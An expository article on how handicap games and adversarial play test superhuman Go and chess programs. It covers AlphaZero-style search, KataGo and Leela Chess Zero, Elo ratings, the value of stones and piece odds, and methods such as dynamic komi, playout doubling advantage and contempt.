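# Handicap games and adversarial play as tests of superhuman game-playing AI

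## Self-play, search and ratings: how programs became stronger than people

Handicap games and adversarial play are two ways of testing a game-playing program that beats every human on even terms. In a handicap game, the weaker side starts with an advantage, such as extra stones in Go or an extra piece in chess. In adversarial play, a person or a second program looks for moves that cause a particular program to make mistakes. Players and researchers use both methods to find out whether a program evaluates positions well in general or only in positions like those it trained on. Most of the evidence comes from Go and chess, where the leading programs combine a neural network with a search that runs the network many times before each move.

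Computers surpassed people at chess before Go. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. A later version beat Ke Jie of China, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017. Programs of this class are superhuman in the sense that they are likely to beat the best human players in even games, which doesn't rule out very bad play in some games.

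### The rules of Go and chess

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a board of 19 by 19 lines, and Black goes first. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty, then takes its stones off the board.

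Most rule sets forbid a move that leaves the player's own stones without a liberty, unless the move captures something. Suppose White has surrounded a black group that encloses a single empty point, called an eye. White can fill the group's outside liberties and then capture it by playing in the eye. If the group encloses two separate eyes, White cannot play in either one, because the white stone would have no liberty and the black group would still have the other eye. A group with two eyes is therefore alive even if its owner never defends it. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is normally dead, but it can still escape if the stones around it also lack two eyes. Each side then races to fill the other's liberties first, and strong players count liberties to work out who will win.

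The game ends when both players pass. Each player's area is the number of points they occupy plus the number they surround, which are called territory. White adds komi, a compensation for moving second that is typically 7.5 points on a full board. The half point prevents draws. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Frank Lantz in a 2026 interview that komi started much lower and rose gradually as players refined their idea of a fair game. Human players agree at the end on which stones are dead and remove them. Programs usually train under the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which every stone still on the board counts, without any such agreement.

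In chess, the aim is to checkmate the opponent's king. Players compare the two sides' pieces on a rough scale where a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and the queen 9, so each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king. An attack on the king can easily be worth more than a rook. Unlike Go with a half-point komi, chess allows draws, and strong players draw often.

### How an AlphaZero-style program picks a move

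For decades the best chess programs scored positions with hand-written features, such as material and king safety, and searched as many positions as the hardware allowed. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) described AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that was given only the rules and learned to play well by playing against itself. Most of the programs in the handicap and adversarial tests follow its design.

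The central component is a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy assigns a probability to every legal move, with high probabilities for moves that look promising. The value estimates the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

The search then builds a tree of possible continuations, one visit at a time. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, the documentation of a chess program on the same plan, sets out the loop. Each visit begins at the current position and follows, at every step, the move with the highest total of

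Q + c × P × √N_total / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average value of the positions already examined after that move, P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of visits it has had, N_total is the number of visits to the position before it, and c is a constant. The search may choose a move because its results so far are good (high Q), or because the policy gives it a high probability and it has had few visits (high P, low N). When the search reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program uses that value to update the averages along the path, always from the point of view of the side to move. After a set number of visits, or when time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, because a high average from a few visits may be luck and a high visit count is less likely to be.

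How widely the search looks depends heavily on the policy. For example, suppose a position has two legal moves and c is 1.1, the constant that *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) uses for the Go program KataGo. Suppose also that the favoured move's average value stays at 0.10 and that an unvisited move counts as 0, as in AlphaZero. If the policy gives the other move a probability of 2 per cent, the search first tries it after about 90 visits. If the probability is 0.1 per cent, the search first tries it after about 10,000. KataGo would take even longer, because it scores unvisited moves below 0 in a position like this. The search can therefore miss a good move entirely if the policy gives it a very low probability.

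Within the part of the tree it examines, the search corrects many of the network's mistakes. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because the program averages over many evaluations, whose errors tend to cancel. Errors cancel when some evaluations are too high and others too low, but if the network misjudges one feature the same way in every position of the subtree, averaging leaves the mistake intact.

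Search adds a great deal of strength. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the strongest KataGo network of its day was comparable to a top-100 European player when it played without search, and well above the best humans when it searched with 4,096 visits per move.

During training, the program uses the same search to play both sides of a game, with 800 visits a move in AlphaZero's case. An optimiser then adjusts the network so that its value moves closer to the game's actual result and its policy moves closer to the share of visits each move received. Because the search plays better than the policy alone, the policy always has a stronger player to imitate. The program then uses the improved network to play the next games. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours and 21 million of Go in 34 hours, using 5,000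 of Google's specialised processors to generate them. In a 100-game match with Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, while examining about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

The same method works for different games, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well. Even within one game, a self-play program learns from positions that two copies of itself reach, so positions that both copies avoid are rare in the data. Programmers add randomness to make the training positions more varied. Wu mixed 25 per cent random noise into the policy at the start of each full training search, varied komi and board size, and gave 5 per cent of games a deliberately odd opening. The network then sees a wider range of positions, but random variation is unlikely to produce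 a plan that takes fifty precise moves to carry out.

### KataGo and Leela Chess Zero

KataGo is an open-source Go program by David Wu, who wrote the 2019 paper on it while working at the trading firm Jane Street. In its main early run, KataGo started from random moves and played 4.2 million games against itself in 19 days, using at most 28 graphics processors. Wu estimated that, at 1,600 search visits a move, its networks reached strong amateur level after 18 hours, strong professional level before the end of the second day, and superhuman level by the middle of the second week at the latest. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's earlier replication of AlphaZero, had needed about fifty times as much computation to reach a somewhat lower level. Volunteers have supplied KataGo's computing power since November 2020. By November 2026, according to the KataGo training site, some 1,500 people had contributed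 106 million training games, and the project had recently switched to transformers, the type of network used in language models.

Unlike AlphaZero, KataGo predicts the score. Besides policy and value, its network estimates who will own each point of the board at the end and the margin of the win or loss. Wu added these predictions to make training more efficient. A win or loss alone carries very little information, so when a network loses because it misjudged one corner, the result doesn't show which part of the board caused the loss. A map of final ownership shows where the error occurred. In a two-day comparison, training without the ownership and score predictions took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

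KataGo also uses its score estimate to choose moves. AlphaZero treats a win by half a point and a win by forty as equal. KataGo's search mainly values the chance of winning, but adds a smaller bonus for points that levels off for large margins. Wu included this bonus to make the program more useful for analysis and handicap games. The point estimates helped make KataGo popular because, as Morse notes, people have always judged Go positions by counting points and could learn from a program that did the same.

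Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0) is the closest equivalent in chess. Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, launched it in January 2018 by adapting Leela Zero, a Go program by Gian-Carlo Pascutto. Leela Chess Zero is also open-source and relies on volunteers, whose computers had played more than 2.5 billion self-play games by June 2025. Most of its recent networks learn from the stored games of earlier runs. Leela's network gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss instead of a single value. Some versions reportedly play at grandmaster level while evaluating one position per move. Leela won the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main contest between chess programs, in 2019 and 2020, and has usually finished second to Stockfish since.

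### What a rating measures

Strength in both games is usually given as an Elo rating, a scale on which the gap between two players predicts the score between them. If A's rating exceeds B's by D points, then A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In Wu's paper, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, a score of 0.5975. The rating difference D is therefore 400 × log₁₀(0.5975 / 0.4025), or about 69 points, plus or minus 36. For comparison, doubling a program's speed may be worth 150 to 250 points, according to the KataGo site.

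The formula gives each player one number, so it assumes that strength carries over from one opponent to the next. Suppose that A beats B in nine games out of ten, and B beats C in nine out of ten. Each result corresponds to a gap of about 382 points, which puts A about 763 points above C, and the formula predicts that A will score 0.99 against C. But C may know a trick that works only on A, and beat A in nine games out of ten. If A and C never meet, the ratings will not reflect this. If all three play each other equally often, each wins half its games and all receive the same rating. The formula then predicts an even match for every pair, although one player in each pair wins nine games out of ten.

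Rock-paper-scissors has this circular structure, and Wang and colleagues produced an example in Go. They trained an adversary that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings but loses to human amateurs, even though KataGo beats human professionals. There had been reasons to doubt that Go at a high level has such cycles. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that cycles become rarer in games such as Go as the players get stronger.

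Developers know that the choice of opponents affects a program's rating. The KataGo site bases its figures on more than two million rating games, using a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but warns that they may be somewhat inflated because KataGo networks play only one another. Lc0's *Unsorted docs from GitHub wiki* similarly warns that self-play matches exaggerate progress compared with matches against other chess programs. Developers still normally test against close relatives because this is the most convenient way to measure a small improvement. The Stockfish team, for example, announced version 19 with a gain of up to 44 Elo over version 18. But close relatives are poor opponents for finding errors. When two programs misjudge the same kind of position in the same way, neither will steer the game towards it to exploit the error, and the shared mistake may never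 lose either of them a game.

Average-case performance is a program's score over the opponents and positions it ordinarily meets, and a rating estimates it for one pool of opponents. Worst-case performance is the program's score against whichever opponent, or from whichever position, suits it least; exploitability expresses this as a loss relative to perfect play. Nobody doubted that Go programs had weak spots, since perfect play is out of reach in a game with roughly 10^172 possible positions, as Wang and colleagues observe. But it was unclear how hard the weak spots would be to find, because self-play tends to expose the easy ones and train them away. Games without a handicap against similar opponents can't answer that question, because they keep reaching positions that the program already judges well. A tester has to change the starting position or the opponent. Two handicap stones, worth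 about 18 points, start a Go program in a position that its own play would never lead to, and an adversary can steer the whole game towards the positions that the program handles worst.

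## Handicaps in Go and chess: the rules and what each is worth

Handicaps give players of unequal strength an even contest. In Go, perhaps half of all games have one. One amateur rank equals roughly one stone, so a 3 kyu player gives a 7 kyu player four stones (lower kyu numbers mean stronger players). In chess, handicaps are called odds. They were most popular in the 18th and 19th centuries, when people often played for money and a master had to offer an amateur a reasonable bet. Odds also served as the first rating system, in which a "rook player" was someone who needed an extra rook against a master. Odds later became rare, partly because chess clocks made it easy to give extra time instead.

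Handicaps also let a teacher play properly against a pupil without winning every game. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world chess champion, disliked using them to teach. He thought pupils who took odds learned to exchange pieces just to simplify the game, and never saw normal openings.

For a superhuman program, handicaps are mainly useful for measurement. Under the Elo formula, a person rated 1,000 points below a program can expect to score about one point in 317 games without a handicap, and a person 1,200 points below about one in 1,000. Telling these two people apart would take thousands of games. If the program gives a handicap that lets the first person score 50 per cent, and the handicap is worth the same to both people, the second should score about 24 per cent. A few dozen games are enough to show that difference.

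### Stones and komi

In a Go handicap game, Black usually has between two and nine stones on the board before White's first move. Traditional rules fix their places on the nine star points, marked intersections in the corners, along the sides and in the centre. Two stones go in opposite corners, four fill all the corners, and nine cover every star point. Some rule sets let Black place the stones anywhere. White's komi normally drops to half a point. In the smallest handicap, Black gets no extra stones and moves first as usual, but White gets little or no komi.

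Players can also start with an empty board and change only the score. With reverse komi, Black both moves first and receives points. Morse told Lantz that he practises against KataGo by taking Black with 35 extra points. This lets him play a normal game from the first move, whereas handicap stones change the opening as well as the score.

### Odds in chess

In chess, the stronger player gives odds by removing some of their own pieces before the game, and normally plays White. If the weaker player has White instead, the name of the odds ends in "and move", as in "knight and move".

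- **Pawn and move:** Black, the stronger player, starts without the f-pawn. Removing a different pawn would open a line for one of Black's own pieces, whereas removing this one mostly exposes the king.
- **Knight:** White starts without one knight. Matches often alternate between the two, because the kingside knight is a slightly smaller loss.
- **Rook:** White starts without the queenside rook and cannot castle on that side.
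- **Queen:** White starts without the queen.
- **Queen for knight:** White starts without the queen and Black without the queenside knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) puts this slightly below odds of two knights.

The usual scale of 3 for a knight, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen is a poor guide to these handicaps. Larry Kaufman argues in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) that those numbers describe endgames. Kaufman is an American grandmaster who co-wrote the chess program Komodo and helps to run Leela's odds games. If the f-pawn counts as 1 at the start, he values a knight at about 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. A rook is worth less at the start because it needs open lines, and the pawns still block them.

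### Limits on time and search

Organisers can also use thinking time as a handicap. In fast games between people, the stronger player may get one or two minutes for the whole game and the weaker player five. Against a program, giving both sides more time has a similar effect, because the person usually gains more from it. Kaufman, in *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match*, announced a 2024 match in which the organisers could raise or lower the time limit after every two games to keep the match close. The Czech grandmaster David Navara would always have an extra knight, and the match would begin at five minutes a side plus three seconds a move.

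Organisers can weaken a program directly by capping the number of nodes, or visits, it searches per move. Leela searched a fixed 20,000 visits per move in its 2025 match with the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin (Naphth, 2025, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*). Under a visit cap, a faster computer doesn't make the program stronger, as it would under a time limit. Organisers can also ban pondering, which is thinking during the opponent's turn. KataGo did not ponder in its 2026 match with Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, though Morse expects the sponsors may allow it in a later match.

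### What two stones are worth

The value of a stone in points follows from komi. Suppose that fair komi is 7 points, meaning that Black would win by 7 with best play if White got no komi. If Black passes on the first turn, White moves first on an empty board and wins by 7 instead. The pass turns Black's 7-point win into a 7-point loss, so a move on the empty board is worth 14 points.

A two-stone game is like a normal game where Black plays, White passes and Black plays again. Black has 7 points for moving first and 14 from White's pass, and White has half a point of komi:

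7 + 14 − 0.5 = 20.5 points

Morse makes the same comparison and describes the handicap as one and a half passes, but values it at about 18 to 18.5 points, so simple addition gives at least 2 points too many. With Morse's estimate of fair komi, about 7.5, the sum is 22, which is even further off.

The sum is too high because it values White's pass as if the board were still empty. Black's first stone has already taken one of the best points, so the next move is worth a little less to either player. A pass costs twice the value of having the move at that moment. If that value has fallen from 7 points to 6, White's pass costs 12 points and Black's lead is

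7 + 12 − 0.5 = 18.5 points

The figure of 6 is only an illustration, but a drop of one point is enough to explain the difference. Fixed placement may lower the total a little more, since Black might prefer to place the stones elsewhere. The total also depends on the starting figure, because the simple sum triples any error in komi. Starting from 6.5 points, the standard komi in Japan and Korea, would give a total of 19.

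A lead of 18 points would be decisive between perfect players. In practice, White has to win the points back through Black's mistakes, and a longer game gives Black more chances to make them. Games on a small board are shorter, so the same number of stones is a much larger handicap there. On a 9×9 board, one full stone makes up for a difference of about six amateur ranks.

### Converting a handicap into a rating difference

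To express a handicap in Elo, let D be the stronger player's rating lead and h the value of the handicap in rating points. The stronger player's expected score is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(D − h)/400))

and the game is even when D = h. Lecture slides from the University at Buffalo give the reasoning behind this. A player's expected score rises along the same kind of S-shaped curve whether one plots it against a rating lead or against extra material, so one advantage can cancel the other. But the slides also warn that the steepness of the material curve depends on how strong the players are, which means that h is not a fixed number.

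Some systems nevertheless convert rating differences into material at a nearly constant rate. Chess.com's guide *Odds Chess* describes its automatic odds as roughly one unit of material for every 100 points of rating difference, though the actual algorithm is more complex.

In 1999 Kaufman made an early estimate, based on real games, of what a pawn is worth in rating points. He took nearly 300,000 games between players rated at least 2300, selected those with a particular material imbalance, and compared the players' results with their ratings. A master who is a pawn down has often given it up for something, such as an attack. Kaufman assumed that this made up for half the pawn on average, which put the full value of a pawn at about 200 points. He checked this against White's first-move advantage, which is worth about 40 points among masters and amounts to half a move, making a full move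 worth 80. A pawn is worth two to three moves in the opening, and two and a half moves again come to 200 points. Counting a knight as 3.5 pawns at the start, he put knight odds at 700 points. Garry Kasparov, then rated 2815, would therefore be an even match for a player rated 2115 when giving knight odds.

Both calculations apply to masters, and Kaufman expected lower values for weaker players. In 2008 he wrote that a knight is worth around 1,000 rating points when the recipient is an international master, the title below grandmaster. By his estimates, an 1800 player could give a knight to a 1400 player, and an 1100 player could give one to a 900 player. For typical eight-year-olds, he put the advantage at perhaps 50 points. Beginners lose pieces so often that an extra one at the start rarely decides the game.

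koedem (2019), in *Human odds games*, asked the chess-programming forum TalkChess how to match odds to ratings, and Kaufman replied with a formula. He started from values for a rapid game (15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move) where the two players' average rating is 2000. For a different average, he multiplied by the square of its ratio to 2000. Knight odds are worth 500 points on this scale, so a 2250 player should be even with a 1750 player. At an average of 2600 the value rises to 845 points, and at 1400 it falls to 245. For Kasparov and the 2115 player, the formula gives about 760 points, fairly close to the earlier 700.

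A much larger set of games gives far lower values. In *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, Pav (2025) took one position from each of about four million games on the chess site Lichess and estimated how much each extra piece changed the odds of winning, after allowing for the players' ratings. His values for giving odds come from positions about seven moves into the game.

| Handicap | Kaufman: value at the start, in f-pawns | Kaufman: rating points, average rating 2000 | Pav: rating points, early in the game |
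|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1 | 100 | 25 |
| Pawn and move | – | 200 | – |
| Knight | 3 | 500 | 100 |
| Rook | 4 | 700 | 175 |
| Queen | 8 | – | 375 |

The players' strength can explain only part of this gap. Even at an average rating of 1500, Kaufman's formula gives 281 points for a knight, nearly three times Pav's figure. A bigger reason is probably that a player who is a knight down after seven moves of an ordinary game may have an attack or be about to win the piece back, while the stronger player in an odds game gets nothing in return for the missing knight. Pav removed positions where the next move was a capture, but that excludes only the simplest cases. He also found that pieces become more valuable as the game goes on, with a knight worth about 240 points after 30 moves. Kaufman's figures are therefore the better guide to odds games, although they rest heavily on his own experience.

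Time limits also change what a handicap is worth. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) puts Leela's performance rating without a queen between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time control. At queen-for-knight odds, allowing one extra second a move lowered its rating by more than 100 points. People needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it, so the extra second added over a minute to a three-minute game. At rook odds, Kaufman compared Leela's results in blitz and classical games (90 minutes a side plus 30 seconds a move) and found a difference of about 600 points, compared with the 500 he would normally expect. The comparison is rough because the blitz opponents were much stronger than the classical ones.

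The break-even rating also depends on the rating list. The Leela Chess Zero project converts one set of queen-for-knight results into about 2582 on the international chess federation's blitz scale, 2860 on Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com. A break-even rating therefore means little without the name of the list and the time limit.

How well a player uses the handicap, or copes with giving it, also depends on style. koedem usually lost to Komodo with an extra rook, then found the games easier after trading a rook for a knight or bishop early on, which left a smaller advantage that was simpler to use. Kaufman (2024), in *LeelaPieceOdds*, reported that the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura reached about 2300 in Chess.com blitz while giving away his queen for at least a knight or bishop in each game. Leela reached 3036 on the same list with a slightly larger handicap. Some of that difference is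 general strength, and some may come from how each plays when behind. Kaufman also cautions that a program's odds rating from games against other programs may not hold against people. In his experience, a change that helps against programs normally helps against people too, but by a different number of points.

### The distance to perfect play

Before programs overtook them, Go professionals sometimes guessed how many stones they would need against a perfect player. The figure Go players usually repeat is three or four, but this is folklore, since nobody had a perfect opponent to test it against.

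Games against strong programs now give some indication of the handicap professionals would need against perfect play. Morse says that the Chinese program FineArt wins about 90 per cent of its two-stone games against professionals, in casual online play at a minute a move. FineArt isn't perfect, so two stones are probably too few against perfect play at that speed. The gap looks smaller in more serious conditions, where Shin won two of his three two-stone games against KataGo. Neither result rules out the traditional guess, because both measure the gap between professionals and particular programs, and nobody knows how far those programs are from perfect play.

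In 2024 Kaufman made a similar guess for chess. He put perfect play at a rating of about 4000 and estimated that a 2000-rated player would be an even match for it in rapid games at odds of two knights. This is also an extrapolation, well beyond any human player's rating.

It is also unclear how a perfect player would handle a handicap. At two stones, every White move loses against perfect replies, so knowing the true result of each move doesn't tell White which one to choose. White could try to lose by as few points as possible, but that assumes Black will make no mistakes. Against a person, a move that is slightly worse in theory but hard to answer may win more often. Lantz compares this to poker, where playing perfectly against a drunk tourist wins less money than exploiting the tourist's mistakes. The number of stones a person needs therefore depends partly on how well the stronger side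 predicts that person's errors.

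## How a program chooses moves when it starts behind

A program that has learned only from even games against itself tends to play handicap games worse than its strength suggests. In self-play, the value of a position is the expected result when both sides continue at the program's level. For White in a two-stone Go game, that result is almost always a loss whatever White plays, because an equal opponent rarely loses an 18-point lead.

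### Why all the moves look alike

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, describe a Go program that models the chance of winning as an S-shaped function of the score:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × lead))

The lead is the expected margin in points, including komi, and is negative for the side that is behind. β measures how certain the estimate is. Suppose β is 0.5 and White finds a move that gains two points. In an even position, White's chance of winning rises from 50 to 73 per cent. If White is 18 points behind, it rises from 0.012 to 0.034 per cent. This second increase is about a thousand times smaller, so the network's ordinary errors can easily hide it.

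When a program's evaluation errors are larger than the differences in value between moves, its search may pick whichever move it overrates most. Baudiš (2011), in *MCTS with Information Sharing*, described this problem in Pachi, a Go program from before neural networks that estimated winning chances by playing out semi-random games. When far behind, Pachi tended to choose moves that those games misjudged and that people could easily refute. Similarly, according to KataGo's methods document, newer AlphaZero-style programs learn to play useless or even self-harming moves that put off a loss.

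The program can also play too quietly. If the values of the possible moves barely differ, the search mostly follows the policy, which learned from even games. White may then play normal moves that give a human opponent few chances to go wrong. Strong human players handle large handicaps better. According to Baudiš, they play patiently and catch up gradually as the opponent makes mistakes.

Training data adds to the problem, because positions where one side is far behind are scarce. AlphaZero resigned lost games during training. KataGo plays them out, but once the losing side's chance of winning has stayed below 5 per cent for five turns, it records fewer of the positions, down to a tenth of them when the chance is close to zero. In the training run that Wu described in 2019, 5 per cent of games were handicap games, with up to three free moves for Black on a full board. But in nine-tenths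 of these, White received enough extra komi to make the game even. Only about one game in 200 therefore had a handicap without compensation, and even in those games the two players were equally strong.

### The best move depends on the opponent

The move most likely to beat a particular opponent depends on how that opponent actually replies, so it may not be the move that gives the best result, or the smallest loss, against an opponent who never makes a mistake.

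For example, suppose White is 18 points behind and has two candidate moves. A quiet move keeps the deficit at 18. A sharp move sets Black a problem with only one good answer. If Black finds the answer, White falls 21 points behind, but if Black misses it, White leads by 4. A perfect opponent always finds it. Suppose a human opponent finds it 70 per cent of the time, and that White goes on to beat this person in 10 per cent of games from 18 points behind, 5 per cent from 21 behind and 95 per cent from 4 ahead. White's chance after the sharp move is then

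0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 95 = 32 per cent

| White's move | Against a perfect opponent | Against the human opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Loses by 18 points | Wins 10 per cent |
| Sharp | Loses by 21 points | Wins 32 per cent |

If the other chances stay the same, the sharp move is better when the person finds the answer less than about 94 per cent of the time. A trap that nearly everyone sees through just loses White three points. To choose well, a program therefore has to distinguish between losing moves and estimate how often its opponent will make a mistake.

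### Dynamic komi and playing for points

Go programmers first tried to help programs distinguish between losing moves. With dynamic komi, the program leaves the real komi unchanged but adds or subtracts imaginary points during its search so that the game looks closer than it is. Go players had suggested this method for years, but programmers were sceptical because it deliberately adds errors to the search.

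Baudiš tested several versions in Pachi. The simplest depends only on the number of handicap stones N and the move number m:

imaginary komi = h × N × (1 − m/M)

The best settings were about 7 points per handicap stone (h), reduced to zero over 200 moves (M). If Pachi received six stones, it treated its score as 42 points lower at the start, 21 points lower at move 100 and unchanged from move 200. A stone is worth about 14 points, so the initial 42 points cancelled only half of the handicap. Any value of h from 4 to 14 worked about equally well.

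A more flexible version starts after the first 20 moves and adjusts the komi during the search. If Pachi's estimated chance of winning falls below 45 per cent, it gives itself another imaginary point, and if the chance rises above 50 per cent, it takes one away. Baudiš limited the imaginary points to 30 in total, because with 100 the search would no longer reflect the real game. Near the end of the game, Pachi stops giving itself points so that it can detect a lost game and resign.

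The formula based on stones helped Pachi when it received a handicap from GNU Go, an older program, but not when it gave one. The flexible version helped in both cases. Pachi with the flexible version also won 54 per cent of even games against unmodified Pachi at 3.6 minutes a game, and 59 per cent at 20 minutes.

SAI, the program by Morandin and colleagues, calculates the imaginary points directly instead of adjusting them step by step. Its network estimates both the lead and β, so the program knows how its chance of winning would change with any number of bonus points. A setting λ between 0 and 1 determines how close to even the position should look:

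target chance = λ × 0.5 + (1 − λ) × actual chance

If White is 18 points behind and β is 0.5, a λ of 1 adds 18 points and makes the game look even. A λ of 0.5 adds 15.8 points and gives White an apparent 25 per cent chance of winning. SAI then evaluates the positions in its search with the same bonus. Another setting, μ, lets it average over a range of bonuses instead of using one. To teach the network about unusual scores, the developers started some training games from the middle of earlier ones, with komi reset to make the position even.

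Morandin and colleagues tested SAI on a 9×9 board, where handicaps count for more. Even with λ at 0, three of its strongest networks, playing White, won 79 per cent of games against a much weaker one after giving up six points of komi. With two black stones on the board and half a point of komi, they won only one game. Raising λ made winning margins much larger against weak opponents but lowered the chance of winning against equal ones. The researchers expected this, since a program that adds imaginary points when it is behind overrates its chances and may take the wrong risks. Using the setting only when SAI was ahead removed most of this drop. They report that SAI can recover from severe disadvantages against weak opponents, but the gain in winning margins is easier to separate from the program's general strength.

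KataGo's bonus for points makes imaginary ones unnecessary. The search maximises the expected value of

utility = u_win + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here u_win is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, x is the final margin in points, b is the width of the board, and c is the weight on the score, which Wu set at 0.5 and later 0.4. At the start of each search, the program sets x₀ to the margin the network currently expects. The curve is steepest at x₀, so gaining a few points can still affect the program's choice of move when it is far behind.

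In the earlier example, White improved from 18 points behind to 16 behind. With c at 0.4, and ignoring uncertainty about the score, this adds about 0.027 to the score part of the utility but only 0.0004 to the part for winning. The score part therefore lets the search distinguish between the two moves. More recent default settings, listed in KataGo's sample configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, split the weight into 0.10 for a fixed score term and 0.30 for one that shifts with the expected score.

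None of these methods estimates how often the opponent will make mistakes. If the search assumes that Black will find the right answer, they all choose the quiet move in the example, because it loses by 18 points rather than 21. With 18 imaginary points, the quiet move would appear to have a 50 per cent chance of winning and the sharp one 18 per cent.

### How KataGo learns to play a weaker opponent

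In January 2020, KataGo also began training for games between unequal opponents. Wu explained the method in *KataGo new run*, on a Go forum where he wrote as lightvector. In a small share of the self-play games, one side searches many more positions than the other but starts with a disadvantage, either handicap stones or a large reverse komi. An extra input to the network indicates which side searches more positions.

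Both sides try to win, and each learns to counter the other. The side with more search visits learns to play aggressively because it does well in complicated positions, where deeper reading helps most. The side with fewer visits learns to play solidly and settle positions early. Its mistakes come from searching less, never from playing badly on purpose.

When KataGo later plays a real handicap game, its network receives an input marking White as the stronger player and Black as the weaker one, and adjusts its policy, value and score estimates. The search doesn't cut the number of visits for either side. The value normally estimates who would win if two equal players finished the game, but with this input it estimates who would win if a strong player finished it against a weak one. A sharp move can therefore get a higher value than a quiet one even if it loses a few points against correct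 play.

The setting that controls this is playoutDoublingAdvantage, or PDA. It gives the assumed difference in search as a number of doublings:

assumed ratio of visits = 2^PDA

*gtp_example.cfg* allows values from −3 to 3, which make KataGo play as if it searches between an eighth as much and eight times as much as its opponent. Positive values make it play more aggressively when behind, and negative values make it play more safely. Since March 2020, KataGo has used negative values by default when it receives handicap stones.

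By default, KataGo sets its playout doubling advantage (PDA) automatically from the handicap and komi. The PDA is capped at 0.045 doublings for each point of the opponent's lead. Taken at face value, this cap would allow a PDA of up to 0.81 for an 18-point lead, or about 1.75 times as many visits as the opponent. The automatic setting affects only the moves KataGo plays, whereas a fixed PDA also changes the winning chances and scores it shows in analysis. Anyone reviewing a handicap game with a fixed PDA will therefore see estimates that assume one player is weaker.

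Training with unequal visits changed how KataGo opened handicap games. According to David Wu (lightvector), earlier versions began games with large handicaps by invading all four corners at the 3-3 points, close to the corner. The new version stopped doing this, although it still favored the move in even games. Wu guessed that these invasions settle the corners too quickly and make the game easy for a weaker player.

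But a copy of KataGo with fewer visits isn't much like a human opponent. Wu expected it to still play at the level of a very strong amateur or better. It also uses the same network as the stronger side, so it probably shares many of that side's misjudgements, and its errors are mainly ones that a deeper search would catch. People make these errors too, but they also get tired, run short of time and misremember sequences. KataGo's release notes, on the page headed *Bigger board sizes (just for fun)*, describe the setting's scaling as "probably still far from optimal" and suggest tuning it to the opponent and the time limit.

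The same notes describe a related change to KataGo's score estimates. Older networks estimated the average final score of self-play games. An extra stone worth about 14 points could appear as a lead of 20, because the losing side took risks to catch up and lost another 6 points on average. Newer networks estimate how many points would make the game even, which is more useful for judging a handicap.

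### Contempt in chess

Chess has no final score that a program could adjust, so the developers of the chess program Leela changed its estimates of wins, draws and losses instead. Contempt is chess programmers' term for a setting that makes a program treat its opponent as weaker. Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster who writes about chess programs, compares it in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* to telling Leela that the opponent is rated 400 points lower and asking for the opening moves most likely to win.

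Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) explains how to use the program's contempt setting. The user enters a rating that represents how accurately the players play, and the difference in rating between them. Leela then uses these to rescale the network's win, draw and loss probabilities. For example, suppose that between equal players one move leads to 5 per cent wins, 50 per cent draws and 45 per cent losses, and another to 20 per cent wins, 20 per cent draws and 60 per cent losses. Both have an expected score of 0.30, but a weaker opponent has more chances to make mistakes after the second move. If rescaling raises the second move's expected score to 0.50 and the first's only to 0.35, Leela will choose the second.

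A given rating difference has less effect when the accuracy rating is higher, according to Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024). For knight odds, the developers first suggested a difference of 250 points with an accuracy rating of 2700. By early 2024, the bot that plays at knight odds used 450 and 3300, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. The two differences are hard to compare directly because the accuracy ratings also differ. Leela also needs the particular network's predicted draw rate from the starting position. With too much contempt, Leela takes risks that even the weaker opponent can punish.

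Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, argues that in odds games, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that Leela often has to sacrifice another pawn or two to do so. Leela often exchanged pieces when this left the opponent with inactive ones, even though it was a piece down and exchanges simplify the game. It then used its pawns to keep those inactive pieces shut in. In one game, it passed up the chance to win back the missing material because doing so would have freed the opponent's position.

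Navara prepared for these tactics before his 2024 match with Leela. His rules were to keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep positions simple, avoid pawn weaknesses and watch the clock. KataGo's weaker side had learned much the same approach in training.

### Networks and searches made for odds

Contempt changes the value of a position but not the policy. The policy still suggests moves suited to even games, so the Leela Chess Zero project recommends at least 10,000 visits for contempt to have its full effect. The search also still looks for the opponent's best replies, including tactics that a player of the assumed rating would probably miss.

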